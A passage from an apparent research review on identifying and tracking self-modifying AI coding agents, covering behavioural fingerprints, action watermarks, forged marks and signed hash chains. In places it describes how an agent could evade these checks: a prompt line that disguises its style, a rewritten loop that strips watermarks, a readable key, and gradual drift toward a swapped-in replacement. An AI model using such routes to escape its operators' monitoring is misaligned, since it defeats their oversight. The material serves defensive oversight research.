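But 0.533 probably overstates the effect of a typical self-modification. Claude 3.5 is the only model that appears in two of the scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, and these work very differently. SWE-agent lets the model choose each action, whereas Agentless has it follow a fixed procedure of finding the fault, patching it and checking the result. Agentless averaged 13 steps whether or not it solved the task, and SWE-agent averaged 33. An agent that gives itself a better file editor changes much less than one moved between these scaffolds. The value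 also comes from a single pair, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies.

### Which habits belong to the model

A much larger study, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, tested whether habits carry over to new code. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each of 111 combinations of model, scaffold and settings as a profile of eight features. These included the share of actions spent reading files, how often the agent switched between kinds of action, and whether it reviewed its changes after the last edit. They split 413 code repositories into two halves and tried to match each profile from one half with the same combination's profile from the other. The closest match was correct 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

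This result is impressive but is weak evidence about rewrites, because 107 of the 111 combinations used the same generic scaffold. The test was mostly of recognising models in a familiar scaffold. Not every combination attempted the same tasks, which may also have made them easier to tell apart. Each profile averaged about 600 runs, far more than an investigator is likely to have.

When Badertdinov and Golubev ran the same model in two scaffolds, some habits changed almost completely. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the scaffold's own editing tool in the generic scaffold and 92% in Claude Code. The share of file reads it made with the scaffold's own tools rose from 5.5% to 90.5%. GPT-5.5 kept more of its habits, and its share of edits made with Python scripts fell only from 69% to 55% in OpenAI's Codex.

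Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before acting, and changing this setting alone can change an agent's habits. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised it from the lowest to the highest level they tested for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the average run grew from 31 actions to 54. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the final edit rose from 13% to 67%. An agent that can edit its own configuration could make the same change by editing one line.

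In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 coding tasks and found habits that depended more on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet had about 350 characters of instructions in SWE-agent and 5,602 in OpenHands, where they prescribed an eight-phase workflow. In SWE-agent it wrote more scripts to reproduce bugs, and in OpenHands it searched more, but the amount of checking was almost the same, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run. A feature that counts checks of any kind might therefore still work after a rewrite that breaks a feature tied to one tool.

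They also found that agents hardly changed their approach to suit the task. SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately whether the fix was simple or complex, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. This stability makes habits more useful for recognition, because an observer can rarely choose the task.

Agents with the same model also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Two agents that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same result on 93% of the tasks. Each solved about 79%, so about 66% of their results would have matched by chance. An investigator could use this pattern only by giving the agent a long series of tasks with known results, which requires its operator's cooperation.

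### Which habits belong to the scaffold

Other habits stay with the scaffold when the model changes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. It kept the system prompts largely identical, so most of the remaining difference came from the scaffolds' code.

| Scaffold | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
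|---|---|---|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose with either model, while changing the model within a scaffold changed token use by at most 35%. The scaffolds' success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points. A rewrite can therefore greatly change an agent's token use while leaving its results almost unchanged, and the model provider can measure token use without seeing the scaffold.

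Vats and Golev also argue that each scaffold has its own pattern of failures. The evidence is good for OpenHands-SDK, which settled on a plausible but wrong solution in 6 of 50 runs with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax. Goose and OpenCode never did this, but they are harder to tell apart from each other because reasoning failures were the most common kind in both. With MiniMax, the clearest difference was that Goose ran out of turns eight times and OpenCode never did, but only Goose had a limit on turns.

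If an agent keeps its scaffold but replaces its model, as in Irregular's experiment, habits like these may remain after the model's own fingerprint is gone. However, Vats and Golev tested only two models and didn't try to identify scaffolds from unlabelled runs.

### Style in pull requests

People who receive an agent's code usually see a pull request (a proposed change to a shared repository, with a title and description) but not the agent's trajectory. Developers often submit an agent's work from their own accounts, so the account name may not show that an agent wrote it.

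Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tried to identify which product produced each of 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The classifier used 41 features of the commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change), the description and the code. Its average F1 score was 97.2%, weighted by each product's number of pull requests. Codex accounted for 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. The classifier identified only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code, which had 458.

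Some of these products sign their work, for example with a line that names Claude as a co-author. A follow-up study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed such lines, along with links to the products and mentions of their names. For a classifier that used only the text of pull requests and commit messages, this lowered the weighted score from 0.973 to 0.947, so most of the signal came from style. The exception was Claude Code, whose score fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Its pull requests in the dataset had been labelled using its signature, so a classifier that reads the signature is partly reading the label.

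The follow-up also changes how to read the first study. The most important feature in that study was how often commit messages ran to several lines, but signatures add lines. When Ghaleb removed the signatures, the share of Copilot's messages with several lines fell from 55% to 2%.

The products differed much more in how they described a change than in the code they wrote. On a more evenly balanced sample, text alone gave a score of 0.89 and code alone 0.59. Relying on text is a weakness for tracking, because a single line in a prompt can change how an agent writes. Ghaleb notes that a developer could make an agent harder to recognise by adding an instruction to a project file that tells it to write plainly. An agent with access to the file could add that instruction itself.

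The closest thing to a test of change over time used pull requests from about seven months to July 2025, with the earliest 70% for training and the latest 30% for testing. The weighted score fell only from 0.947 to 0.933. The average that counts every product equally fell further, from 0.805 to 0.749, because the less common products became harder to recognise. Re-enrolment needs few labelled examples but is imperfect. When Ghaleb used ten labelled pull requests to add a product the system had never seen, the average score across all five products was 0.67.

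Neither this work nor the study by Vats and Golev follows one agent through its own rewrites. The pull requests come from products with many users, and any updates during those seven months reached all of them at once. The company's agent could change far more than the average Copilot user's agent did, or in ways that no one else's agent does.

### Measuring the direction of an edit

An operator who can read an agent's files can look for changes there instead of inferring them from its behaviour. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) measure whether an edit to a skill file makes an agent more or less inclined to do a particular thing. They tested the method on the tendency to seek sensitive data, such as passwords.

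They started with 63 public skill files and wrote changed versions that clearly raised or lowered this tendency, which gave them 68 pairs. Each pair got a label between −1 (much more careful with data) and +1 (much more eager to collect it). An embedding model turned every file into a list of 4,096 numbers. The score of an edit is then

$$s_t = \mathbf{w} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_{t-1}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_{t-1} \rVert} + b$$

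where $\mathbf{e}_{t-1}$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ are the embeddings of the file before and after the edit, each scaled to length 1. The fraction is the direction in which the edit moved the file. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction that best predicts the labels, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means that the edit made the file more data-seeking.

Leshin and colleagues left out each of the 68 pairs in turn, predicted its sign from the others, and got 62 right (91.2%). All six errors had scores close to zero. Keyword rules got only 63.2% right, partly because they couldn't tell an instruction to collect passwords from a warning not to. GPT-5.4 got every sign right when simply asked, so the trait score's main advantages are that it is fast and always gives the same result for the same edit.

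Most real edits have nothing to do with passwords, but the test included no such edits, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag a harmless change. Leshin and colleagues also ran the method on a working assistant, where the highest-scoring edit added instructions for connecting to remote machines and creating virtual machines.

To follow an agent over time, they suggest adding up the scores of consecutive edits. The formula causes a problem here because it removes the size of each edit and keeps only its direction. If an agent makes a change in ten small edits that all point the same way, the total will be roughly ten times what it would get for making the same change at once. Without the scaling, the intermediate versions would cancel out:

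$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_{t-1}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_n - \mathbf{e}_0)$$

The total would then depend only on the first and last versions, however many edits came between them.

A trait score can't identify an agent, since two unrelated agents that add the same instruction will get similar scores. It also reflects only the files used to compute it. If an operator reverses an edit, the scores for the edit and its reversal roughly cancel, although Tallam's rollback experiment suggests that the agent's memory may keep its behaviour from returning to what it was.

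### Asking an agent who it is

Some operators give an agent a written identity, with a name, a mission and values, and want the agent to keep it. The agent may drift from that identity even if nothing is edited. According to *Measuring What Persists* (2026), agents gradually lose their specified character over a long session, and the loss begins before human raters notice it.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, built a benchmark called PAI-Bench to test how well agents keep a declared identity. They wrote 16 invented profiles, each with a name, a parent agent, a mission, values and rules about who may change the profile. They installed each profile in the startup files of three agents, each based on a different GPT-5.6 model, and ran 32 test conversations with each of the 48 agents.

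All 48 agents named their parent when asked directly. When asked to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from and what they were there to do, only one did. In those descriptions, 14 gave their own assigned name and 39 gave the label of the software they were running in. Much of the difference came from the wording of the question. In a follow-up with eight profiles, no agent initially gave all three identifiers that Zhao and Zhao were looking for, but seven did when the identifiers were named in the question.

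An agent's description of itself is therefore a poor fingerprint, because asking for it mainly tests whether the agent can read its own profile. The copy on the second machine would give the same answers, and so would an unrelated agent whose operator had obtained the profile. Zhao and Zhao also tested separate new installations and didn't follow any agent through a change of model or scaffold.

### Matching the first version or the last

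Suppose the company records how often each version of its agent uses each action. It could compare each new version with the first one or with the one just before it. Both rules need a threshold. In this example, a version counts as the same agent if the divergence between the two records is at most 0.10.

The agent starts with the habits from the earlier example, half reading and half editing. In each rewrite, it replaces some of its edits with tests.

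| Version | Read | Edit | Test | Divergence from the first version | Divergence from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | – | – |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.07 |

If the company compares each new version with the first, it stops recognising the agent at version 2, although every version descends directly from the one before. It could raise the threshold to 0.30 and keep recognising the agent until version 3. But at that threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student trained on its trajectories would also count as one agent, because their divergence is only 0.25.

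Matching each version against the previous one accepts all four rewrites, but by version 4 the agent has exactly the same habits as the other company's agent from the earlier example. If somebody swapped the two, the next comparison would show a divergence of 0, and the record would continue with the wrong agent. An attacker could set this up deliberately by making small changes to the prompt until the agent behaves like its intended replacement.

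A lower threshold slows this down but doesn't stop it. At 0.10, an agent that only edits can become one that only runs tests, the largest divergence possible, in four rewrites. Its share of tests could go from 0 to 16%, 50%, 84% and 100% without any single step exceeding the threshold. Ordinary mistakes also add up. If each comparison is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 comparisons is entirely correct only about 36% of the time.

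Perrier and Bennett include both kinds of comparison in their framework. They measure total drift from an agent's starting description, while their persistence score compares each version with the next:

$$P = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{t=1}^{D-1}\left(1 - \frac{d(F_t, F_{t+1})}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $F_t$ describes the agent at time $t$, $D$ is the number of versions and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two of them. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) For the five versions in the table, $P$ is about 0.91 out of 1, even though the distance between the first and last versions is $d_{\max}$. A high persistence score therefore shows that an agent changed gradually, but it may still have changed a lot.

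The company can use both rules together. Comparing each version with the previous one would catch a sudden replacement, and comparing it with the first would show when small changes had accumulated. Once the total change passed a limit, a person could check the edits and, if they were legitimate, make the current version the new reference. That person would need to know what caused the changes, because habits alone can't distinguish legitimate drift from a slow takeover.

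If every old version still exists, an investigator can also look back through them for the source of a behaviour. Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied groups of three to seven agents that revised their own programs and borrowed functions from one another. They planted a change that let certain requests skip a confirmation step, then tried to trace it from an affected program to the agent and version it came from. Later rewrites had often altered the borrowed code, so comparing the text wasn't enough.

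The method puts another agent's version of the function into the affected program and runs it on a fixed set of inputs. If the program still responds the same way, that agent is a possible source. The method then starts from the most likely source and searches again for an earlier one. It found the exact origin, or correctly found that there was no outside source, in 96.8% of 158 cases. Directly comparing the affected program with every version from the other agents, without repeating the search, was right in 77.2%. The gap was widest in the 16 cases where the code had spread through a branching tree of agents and an unrelated agent had independently developed the same fault. The repeated search found the origin in all 16, and the direct comparison found it in four.

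The task was easier than following a whole agent because a function that routes requests always gives the same output for the same input, whereas an agent's actions vary from run to run. Yu and Cui also had a dated copy of every version. If the company's agent overwrites its old files each time it improves them, an investigator will have only the latest version, with no earlier ones to trace it back through.

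## Watermarks in an agent's actions

An agent's natural fingerprint can change whenever it rewrites itself, so an operator or provider can add a watermark to make the agent recognisable. They use a secret key to influence some of the agent's choices, and anyone with the key can then test a trajectory for the watermark.

### How a key can influence a choice

An agent often has several equally useful next steps. To find a bug, the company's agent might search the code for a function name, list a folder or open a likely file. A marking program combines the secret key with some detail of the situation, such as the step number, in a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The program uses the output to divide the available actions into two groups, often called green and red, and makes the green ones more likely. The division changes at each step, so the program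 doesn't favour any one action throughout the run. A verifier with the key can later recalculate every division and count how many of the agent's choices were green.

Text watermarks work similarly, by favouring certain words. But Wang and colleagues point out that a text watermark may disappear when a response becomes a tool call, because the log then records the action and not the model's wording.

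### The count test

Suppose a trajectory contains $N$ choices, of which $X$ are green, and an unmarked agent would choose green with probability $p_0$. The verifier calculates how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{X - Np_0}{\sqrt{Np_0(1-p_0)}}$$

If half of 100 choices are expected to be green, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so a count of 65 gives $z = 3$. An unmarked agent would reach 65 or more about once in 570 such runs, so testing 10,000 unmarked trajectories at this threshold would produce about 18 false matches.

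The same false-positive rate applies to every key, so a verifier who tried 1,000 operators' keys on one unmarked trajectory would expect about two to match by chance. Searching for an unknown owner therefore requires a much stricter threshold than checking one suspected owner.

Short runs provide little evidence. If 13 of 20 choices are green, the share is still 65%, but $z$ is only 1.34, and an unmarked agent would make at least that many green choices 13% of the time. Doubling $z$ at a constant share takes four times as many choices.

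Many steps can't carry a watermark because the agent has only one sensible action. In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found only about 1.4 usable choices per task on ToolBench, a benchmark where agents select from many online services. At that rate, 100 choices would take about 70 tasks. Runs on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, had 23 to 25 steps each.

The calculation also assumes that every choice is a separate coin toss. This assumption can fail if the hash uses the agent's recent actions, because a repeated routine then gets the same green and red groups each time. Suppose the 100 choices consist of ten different choices, each repeated ten times in the same circumstances. The run then counts as only ten coin tosses, and an unmarked agent would reach 65 green choices about 17% of the time.

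*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same trajectory with 1,000 random wrong keys. Repetition affects those scores too, so the verifier can check whether the true key scores higher than nearly all of the wrong ones.

### Marking choices without making the agent worse

An early scheme for agents raised the probability of the green actions. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Agent Guide* on simulated social-media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. In each round, a model gave a probability for each of the six actions. The program used the key and the round number to select at least three of them, raised their probabilities by at least 50%, and then rescaled all six to sum to 1. Over 50 rounds, the average $z$ for each of six types of user was between 4.24 and 4.67,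 above the threshold of 2. No unmarked run scored above 1.41.

These scores mean about 40 or 41 of the 50 choices were green. A 50% increase would produce only about 30 if the green actions started with half the probability, so the test probably used a much stronger tilt. A strong tilt is easy to detect, but it also makes the agent take more actions it would otherwise have avoided.

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how watermarking affects task completion on ALFWorld. Biasing the agent's choices lowered the share of completed tasks from 89.5% to 78.8%. With AgentMark, which leaves the agent's stated probabilities unchanged, the share was 89.3%.

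AgentMark asks the model to give a probability for each possible next action. A program would normally make a random draw from that list, but AgentMark lets the key and a hidden identifier determine the draw. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for searching the code, 30% for opening a file and 20% for running the tests. AgentMark divides them into three cases, within which every action is equally likely:

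| Probability of the case | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| 20% | Search |
| 20% | Search, open a file |
| 60% | Search, open a file, run the tests |

Searching still totals 50%, with 20% from the first case, 10% from the second and 20% from the third. The key selects the case, and the next bits of the identifier select an action within it. The first case carries no information because it has only one action. In the second, the choice of action carries one bit, which a verifier with the key can recover.

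The marked agent's actions carried an average of 1.2 bits per step on ALFWorld and 0.49 on ToolBench. In a test with a 128-bit identifier, the rate of false matches roughly halved with each bit collected beyond 128 and fell below 1% at 136 bits. At ToolBench's average of 4.93 bits per task, collecting 136 bits would take about 28 tasks.

### Missing steps

Agent Guide's hash depends on the round number. If step 10 is missing from the log, the verifier compares step 11 with the groups for step 10, and every later comparison is wrong too.

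An and colleagues' scheme, SeqWM, uses the previous three actions in place of the round number. A missing action then spoils at most four comparisons: its own and the three in which it forms part of the history. SeqWM also divides the actions in eight independent ways at once and adjusts the probability of each action $b$:

$$P'(b) \propto P(b)\, e^{\gamma s(b)/8}$$

Here $s(b)$ is the number of divisions in which the action is green, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the tilt. At the default strength of 2, the tilt favors an action that is green in six divisions over one that is green in two by a factor of about 2.7.

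An and colleagues tested three small open models on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, the true key scored higher than at least 99% of the wrong keys. Detection stayed nearly perfect when they removed a few actions and declined gradually as they removed up to half.

They failed to detect Agent Guide or AgentMark reliably in the same test, but this is weak evidence against AgentMark, which doesn't normally read an identifier by testing whether a mark is present. Gao and colleagues detected AgentMark easily on unedited ToolBench logs, with a $z$ of 15.85.

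### Logs that someone else controls

TRACE is meant for cases where a reseller passes off a developer's agent as its own and also controls the evidence, because it handles customers' requests and keeps the logs. TRACE puts two kinds of watermark in each trajectory. One is tied to recent actions and can survive deletions, but it is lost if those actions are rewritten. TRACE therefore adds a mark tied to position, which can survive rewriting but not deletions.

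The first mark is in the choice of action. The key and the preceding actions give each available action $b$ a number $r_b$ between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of $r_b^{1/P(b)}$. For the three actions in the earlier example, the numbers might be:

| Action | Probability $P(b)$ | Keyed number $r_b$ | $r_b^{1/P(b)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
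| Open a file | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Run the tests | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The agent runs the tests this time, but over many steps it takes each action as often as its original probability implies. The mark is detectable because the chosen actions tend to have high keyed numbers. The verifier recalculates the number $r$ for each chosen action and scores it as $-\ln(1-r)$, which is 2.3 here and averages 1 for an unmarked agent.

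The strength of the evidence depends on how open the choice was. Gao and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average score} \ge 1 + \frac{H}{2}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the choice, measured with natural logarithms. Their exact formula gives an average of 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely actions, so about 36 such choices would give an expected $z$ of 3. If one action has a probability of 95%, the average is only 1.16 and it takes about 345 choices. A choice with only one option adds no evidence.

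The second mark is the number of log entries after each decision. The key and the position determine whether there are one or two, and the second entry only repeats information the agent already has. Rewording an entry doesn't change the count. If all 30 usable decisions in a run match the expected counts, the probability that this happened by chance is about one in a billion.

Gao and colleagues tested both marks on ToolBench with a detection threshold of $z = 2$. When they deleted 70% of the recorded observations, the first mark's $z$ fell from 11.34 to 4.06, still above the threshold, but the second mark fell below the threshold at around 50% deletion. When a language model replaced recorded actions with plausible alternatives, the first mark failed but the second mark's $z$ stayed at 14.34. The two marks failed together only when heavy deletion was combined with heavy rewriting. The deletion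 test was milder than the SeqWM test, in which whole actions were missing, because it removed only observations and kept every decision.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first mark was detectable in 87% to 94% of single ALFWorld trajectories. On ToolBench, one trajectory wasn't enough, but the second mark was detectable in every group of ten trajectories. Success rates stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the unmarked agent's. The main drawback was 11 or 12 extra log entries per household task.

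### Renamed actions

A self-modifying agent could rename its actions without trying to hide anything. If the company's agent writes its own search tool, the log will show the new tool's name instead of a standard command. A verifier whose hash uses exact names would then calculate the wrong groups.

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents SBW, a scheme that marks groups of actions with similar meanings. SBW converts the names and descriptions of 2,128 tools into embeddings and uses these to sort the tools into 100 groups. The key then assigns each group one colour, green or red, so a renamed tool usually keeps its colour.

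They tested SBW on five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using 600 ToolBench trajectories from each and pooling 20 trajectories per check. The comparison was a version of SeqWM that used exact names. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the shares of marked samples detected were:

| Change to the log | Exact names | Groups of similar actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Actions reworded | 0.05–0.17 | 0.49–0.66 |
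| 30% of steps deleted | 0.81–0.93 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Both | 0.03–0.08 | 0.21–0.34 |

SBW works much better than the exact-name version when names change, but worse when they stay the same. On ALFWorld, SBW detected 92% to 97% of reworded samples, while the exact-name version detected at most 1%.

The advantage doesn't extend to every earlier scheme. On the same trajectories with reworded actions, AgentMark was detectable in 63% of samples with a 16-bit identifier, compared with 53% for SBW. With a 64-bit identifier, AgentMark was never detectable. It also recovered only 16.8% of its bits when Huang and colleagues reworded the observations the agent reads. Ji and colleagues note that this test kept the key for each step fixed, although in AgentMark's design a reworded context would also change the key.

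With SBW, the agent chose the same action as the unmarked agent in only 72% to 83% of ToolBench steps. The tools in that test didn't return real results, so the test can't measure how much the different choices would affect the agent's work.

### Forged marks

A forged mark could lead an investigator to blame the wrong operator. Ji and colleagues found that every forgery passed when the groups of similar actions were public. Making the groups depend on the secret key reduced the share of forgeries that passed to 21% at the default setting and to 1.2%, about the false-positive rate, at the best setting.

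Those forgeries used new actions. When forgeries instead reused parts of the owner's genuine trajectories, the most successful kind passed 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The genuine trajectories passed 88% to 98% of the time. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related weakness: reusing a session allowed forgeries to be attributed to the owner.

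A match is therefore evidence that a trajectory contains marked behaviour, but not that the owner's agent carried out those actions on that occasion. An owner with complete logs can at least check whether the disputed trajectory nearly duplicates an earlier one.

### Finding the altered part of a log

A log can still carry its owner's mark after someone changes a few entries, so *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one mark to identify a coding agent's owner and another to locate tampering.

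For the owner's mark, the key selects about 30% of file names. When the agent first reads a selected file, a wrapper around the agent chooses between two similar ways of reading it. Each choice encodes an equation about a six-bit label, such as "the first and fourth bits are different", and the verifier combines the equations to find the label. Zeng and colleagues recovered the label from all 27 batches of 50 trajectories, which covered three agents and three models. After they randomly altered 20% of the actions, they recovered it at least 96.3% of the time. But they tested only one label, and six bits allow only 64.

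The wrapper adds read-only actions, called seals, to reveal tampering. A keyed hash of the preceding stretch of work determines which of twelve types of seal to use. If someone alters that stretch, the seal has about a one in twelve chance of still matching. Further seals cover pairs of stretches and the end of the run.

TrajMark detected 95.5% to 100% of single changes. In a separate test of random changes, it narrowed the location of 95.8% of them to a region of the log, and the median region was 15 actions long. Since an average trajectory had about 41 actions, an investigator might have to check more than a third of it. The seals cover the order, type and target file of edits and tests, but not the full commands or their output.

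In SWE-agent, one of the three agents, the seals added about seven actions per run, a 22% increase. Overall, the three agents solved 26.9% of tasks with TrajMark and 26.3% without it.

### Where the mark is applied

AgentMark and TrajMark work outside the model, so an operator can use them with a model rented from a provider. But in the company's set-up, the marking program would sit in the folder that the agent can edit. The agent might remove the mark by accident while writing a faster control loop. It could also read the key, and anyone with TrajMark's key can create a valid mark for any label. Zeng and colleagues exclude a compromised wrapper or key from their claims.

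In TRACE, the developer that serves the agent applies the marks and keeps the keys. A model provider could do something similar on its own servers, where an agent that edits its scaffold can't reach the code that applies the marks. The provider also wouldn't need the operator's cooperation, which matters if the operator is hostile or absent.

To watermark an agent's actions, the provider has to be able to recognise when the agent is choosing between them. Mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, bash, so its choice of tool can't carry a watermark. The provider would have to mark the choice between commands instead, and there is no fixed list of those. A separate key for each account could link a trajectory to the company that holds the account, but a single key for all customers would identify only the provider's service.

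An operator can get some of the same protection by running the marking program outside the container that holds the agent. The expected effects of each arrangement are:

| What the agent does | Mark in files it can edit | Marking program outside its reach | Mark applied by the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its prompt | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Writes a new tool | Weakens if the program doesn't recognise the tool | Weakens if the program doesn't recognise the tool | Weakens if the provider can't recognise the choice |
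| Rewrites its control loop | May stop | Continues if actions still pass through the program | Continues if the provider can still recognise the choices |
| Copies its folder to a second machine | The copy has the mark and the key | The copy has no mark | Continues if the copy uses the same provider |
| Switches to another provider's model | Continues | Continues | Stops |

If the agent's operator runs the model on its own hardware, as in Irregular's experiment, there may be no outside provider to apply the mark. Some schemes instead try to pass a mark into a model through training. Gao and colleagues describe AgentWM, which favours certain sequences of actions over equivalent ones, so that a model trained to imitate the agent learns the same preference. ActHook plants marked actions in trajectories that others may use as training data. Such marks could help link an imitator to the agent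 it learned from, even if the two have different scaffolds.

None of the papers on Agent Guide, AgentMark, SeqWM, TRACE, SBW or TrajMark reports a test on an agent that edits its own prompt, tools or code. The closest evidence is a second TrajMark experiment that tested changes of model, combining three agents, three models and three programming languages. The owner's label was recoverable in all 27 combinations without retuning, so a mark in the scaffold can work with different models. But each agent needed its own adapter, and Zeng and colleagues recommend rechecking the system after any change to the model or the tools.

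SBW's results with reworded actions are encouraging for an agent that replaces one search tool with another. They are less informative about an agent like Live-SWE-agent, which might write a tool that searches, edits and tests in one step. Such a tool would turn three choices into one, so each run would contain less evidence of the watermark even if the marking program recognised the tool.

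## Cryptographic identifiers and signed records of change

Fingerprints and watermarks provide only probabilistic evidence that an observer has found the right agent. A cryptographic check gives a definite answer, because a file either matches a hash or doesn't. For an agent that edits itself, the hard part is choosing what the hash should cover.

### Hashes, signing keys and hash chains

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who approved the file. To show that, an operator creates a pair of keys, signs the hash with the private key and publishes the public key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that a holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

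A hash chain protects a whole sequence of records, because each record's hash depends on the one before it:

$$h_n = H(\text{record}_n,\; h_{n-1})$$

Suppose the software company logs its agent's changes in this way. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

| Record | Change | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company creates the agent | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent adds "run every test" to its prompt | 7c1e | b204 |
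| 3 | The agent adds an editing script | b204 | 19fa |

If someone later alters record 2, its hash will no longer be b204, so it won't match the hash stored in record 3. They could also recompute record 3, but then the last hash would no longer be 19fa. An insider with the private key could rewrite and re-sign the entire chain, and the result would look valid to anyone who hadn't kept a copy of 19fa. Someone outside the company therefore needs to store the latest hash from time to time.

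### What the identifier should cover

Suppose a bank has approved the company's agent and wants to recognise it next week. If the identifier is a hash of every file in the agent's folder, the bank will reject the agent after a single edit. If the identifier is a public key, the bank will accept the agent after any number of edits, but it will also accept any other program that has the private key.

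Four recent designs are meant to avoid this dilemma. Each keeps a different thing constant: the program, the names of the agent's capabilities, the limits of its authority, or its line of descent.

### Committing to the program

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the program itself as the agent's identity. The identifier combines a name, a cryptographic commitment to the program, a hash of the agent's security settings and an identifier for its owner. The owner publishes it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter.

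The agent then has to prove that it is running the published program. It does this with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that the program produced a given output from given inputs, without revealing the private inputs. An attacker who steals the agent's key and runs altered code can produce valid signatures, but can't produce a proof that matches the published commitment.

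Authentication has three stages:

1. A camera scans the owner's face, and the agent proves that the scan is close enough to a template stored in its settings.
2. The agent proves that its settings match the hash on the blockchain.
3. At every turn, the agent proves that the previous proof was valid, that the model's reply came from a named server and that the program handled the reply correctly.

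Each proof includes a check of the one before, so the last proof covers the whole run. An attacker can't remove or reorder a step, such as the approval of a payment, without invalidating that proof.

The proof can show that a reply came from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which model wrote it, because the model runs outside the virtual machine. The company would still need a behavioural test such as LIDAR to detect a secret change of model. The face check also looks weaker than intended. It proves only that two lists of 128 numbers are similar, and one of those lists is in the agent's settings. Someone who copied the settings could submit that list as if it were a new scan, unless something else proved that the scan came from a camera.

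Lin and colleagues tested their prototype on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip. Each turn took 38 to 40 seconds to prove and less than a tenth of a second to verify. The proof grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn, from 737 after the first to 1,236 after the third, although the paper's appendix gives a constant size of 150 to 250 kilobytes. If the measured growth continued, a mini-SWE-agent run that used all 250 steps would take about two hours and 40 minutes to prove, and the proof would reach about 63 megabytes. That might be acceptable for approving a large payment, but not for routine bug fixes.

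Any edit to the program changes the commitment. The owner can record the new version with updateAgent(), which stores timestamps and version numbers. Updating used about a quarter as much blockchain computation as registering a new agent. These records could in principle give the agent a lineage, but the owner would have to authorise an update every time the agent rewrote itself, which could be every few steps for an agent like Live-SWE-agent.

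The company could commit only to the control loop and treat the agent's scripts as data that the loop passes to bash. The identifier would then stay the same when the agent writes a new script, but it would cover very little of what the agent does.

### Leaving version numbers out of the hash

Robot makers have a similar problem when they update a certified machine. They often try a new version on a small share of the work before adopting it fully, a practice known as canary deployment. If the identifier changes with every upgrade, a fleet of a million robots upgraded weekly would need a million changes a week in certification, insurance and regulatory records. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, give this example to explain why they keep version numbers out of the identifier:

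$$\text{identity} = H(\text{prompt},\ \text{environment policy},\ \text{runtime policy},\ \text{capability names},\ \text{persona},\ \text{runtime version})$$

The persona is a profile that the operator assigns to the robot, and the runtime is the software that supervises it. Upgrading the "grasp" capability from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 doesn't change the hash, because the hash includes a capability's name but not its version. Adding a capability with a new name changes the hash, as does editing the persona or a policy. A new prompt or runtime version would also change it under Qin and colleagues' formula, although they write that a changed hash always means a change to the capabilities, persona or policies.

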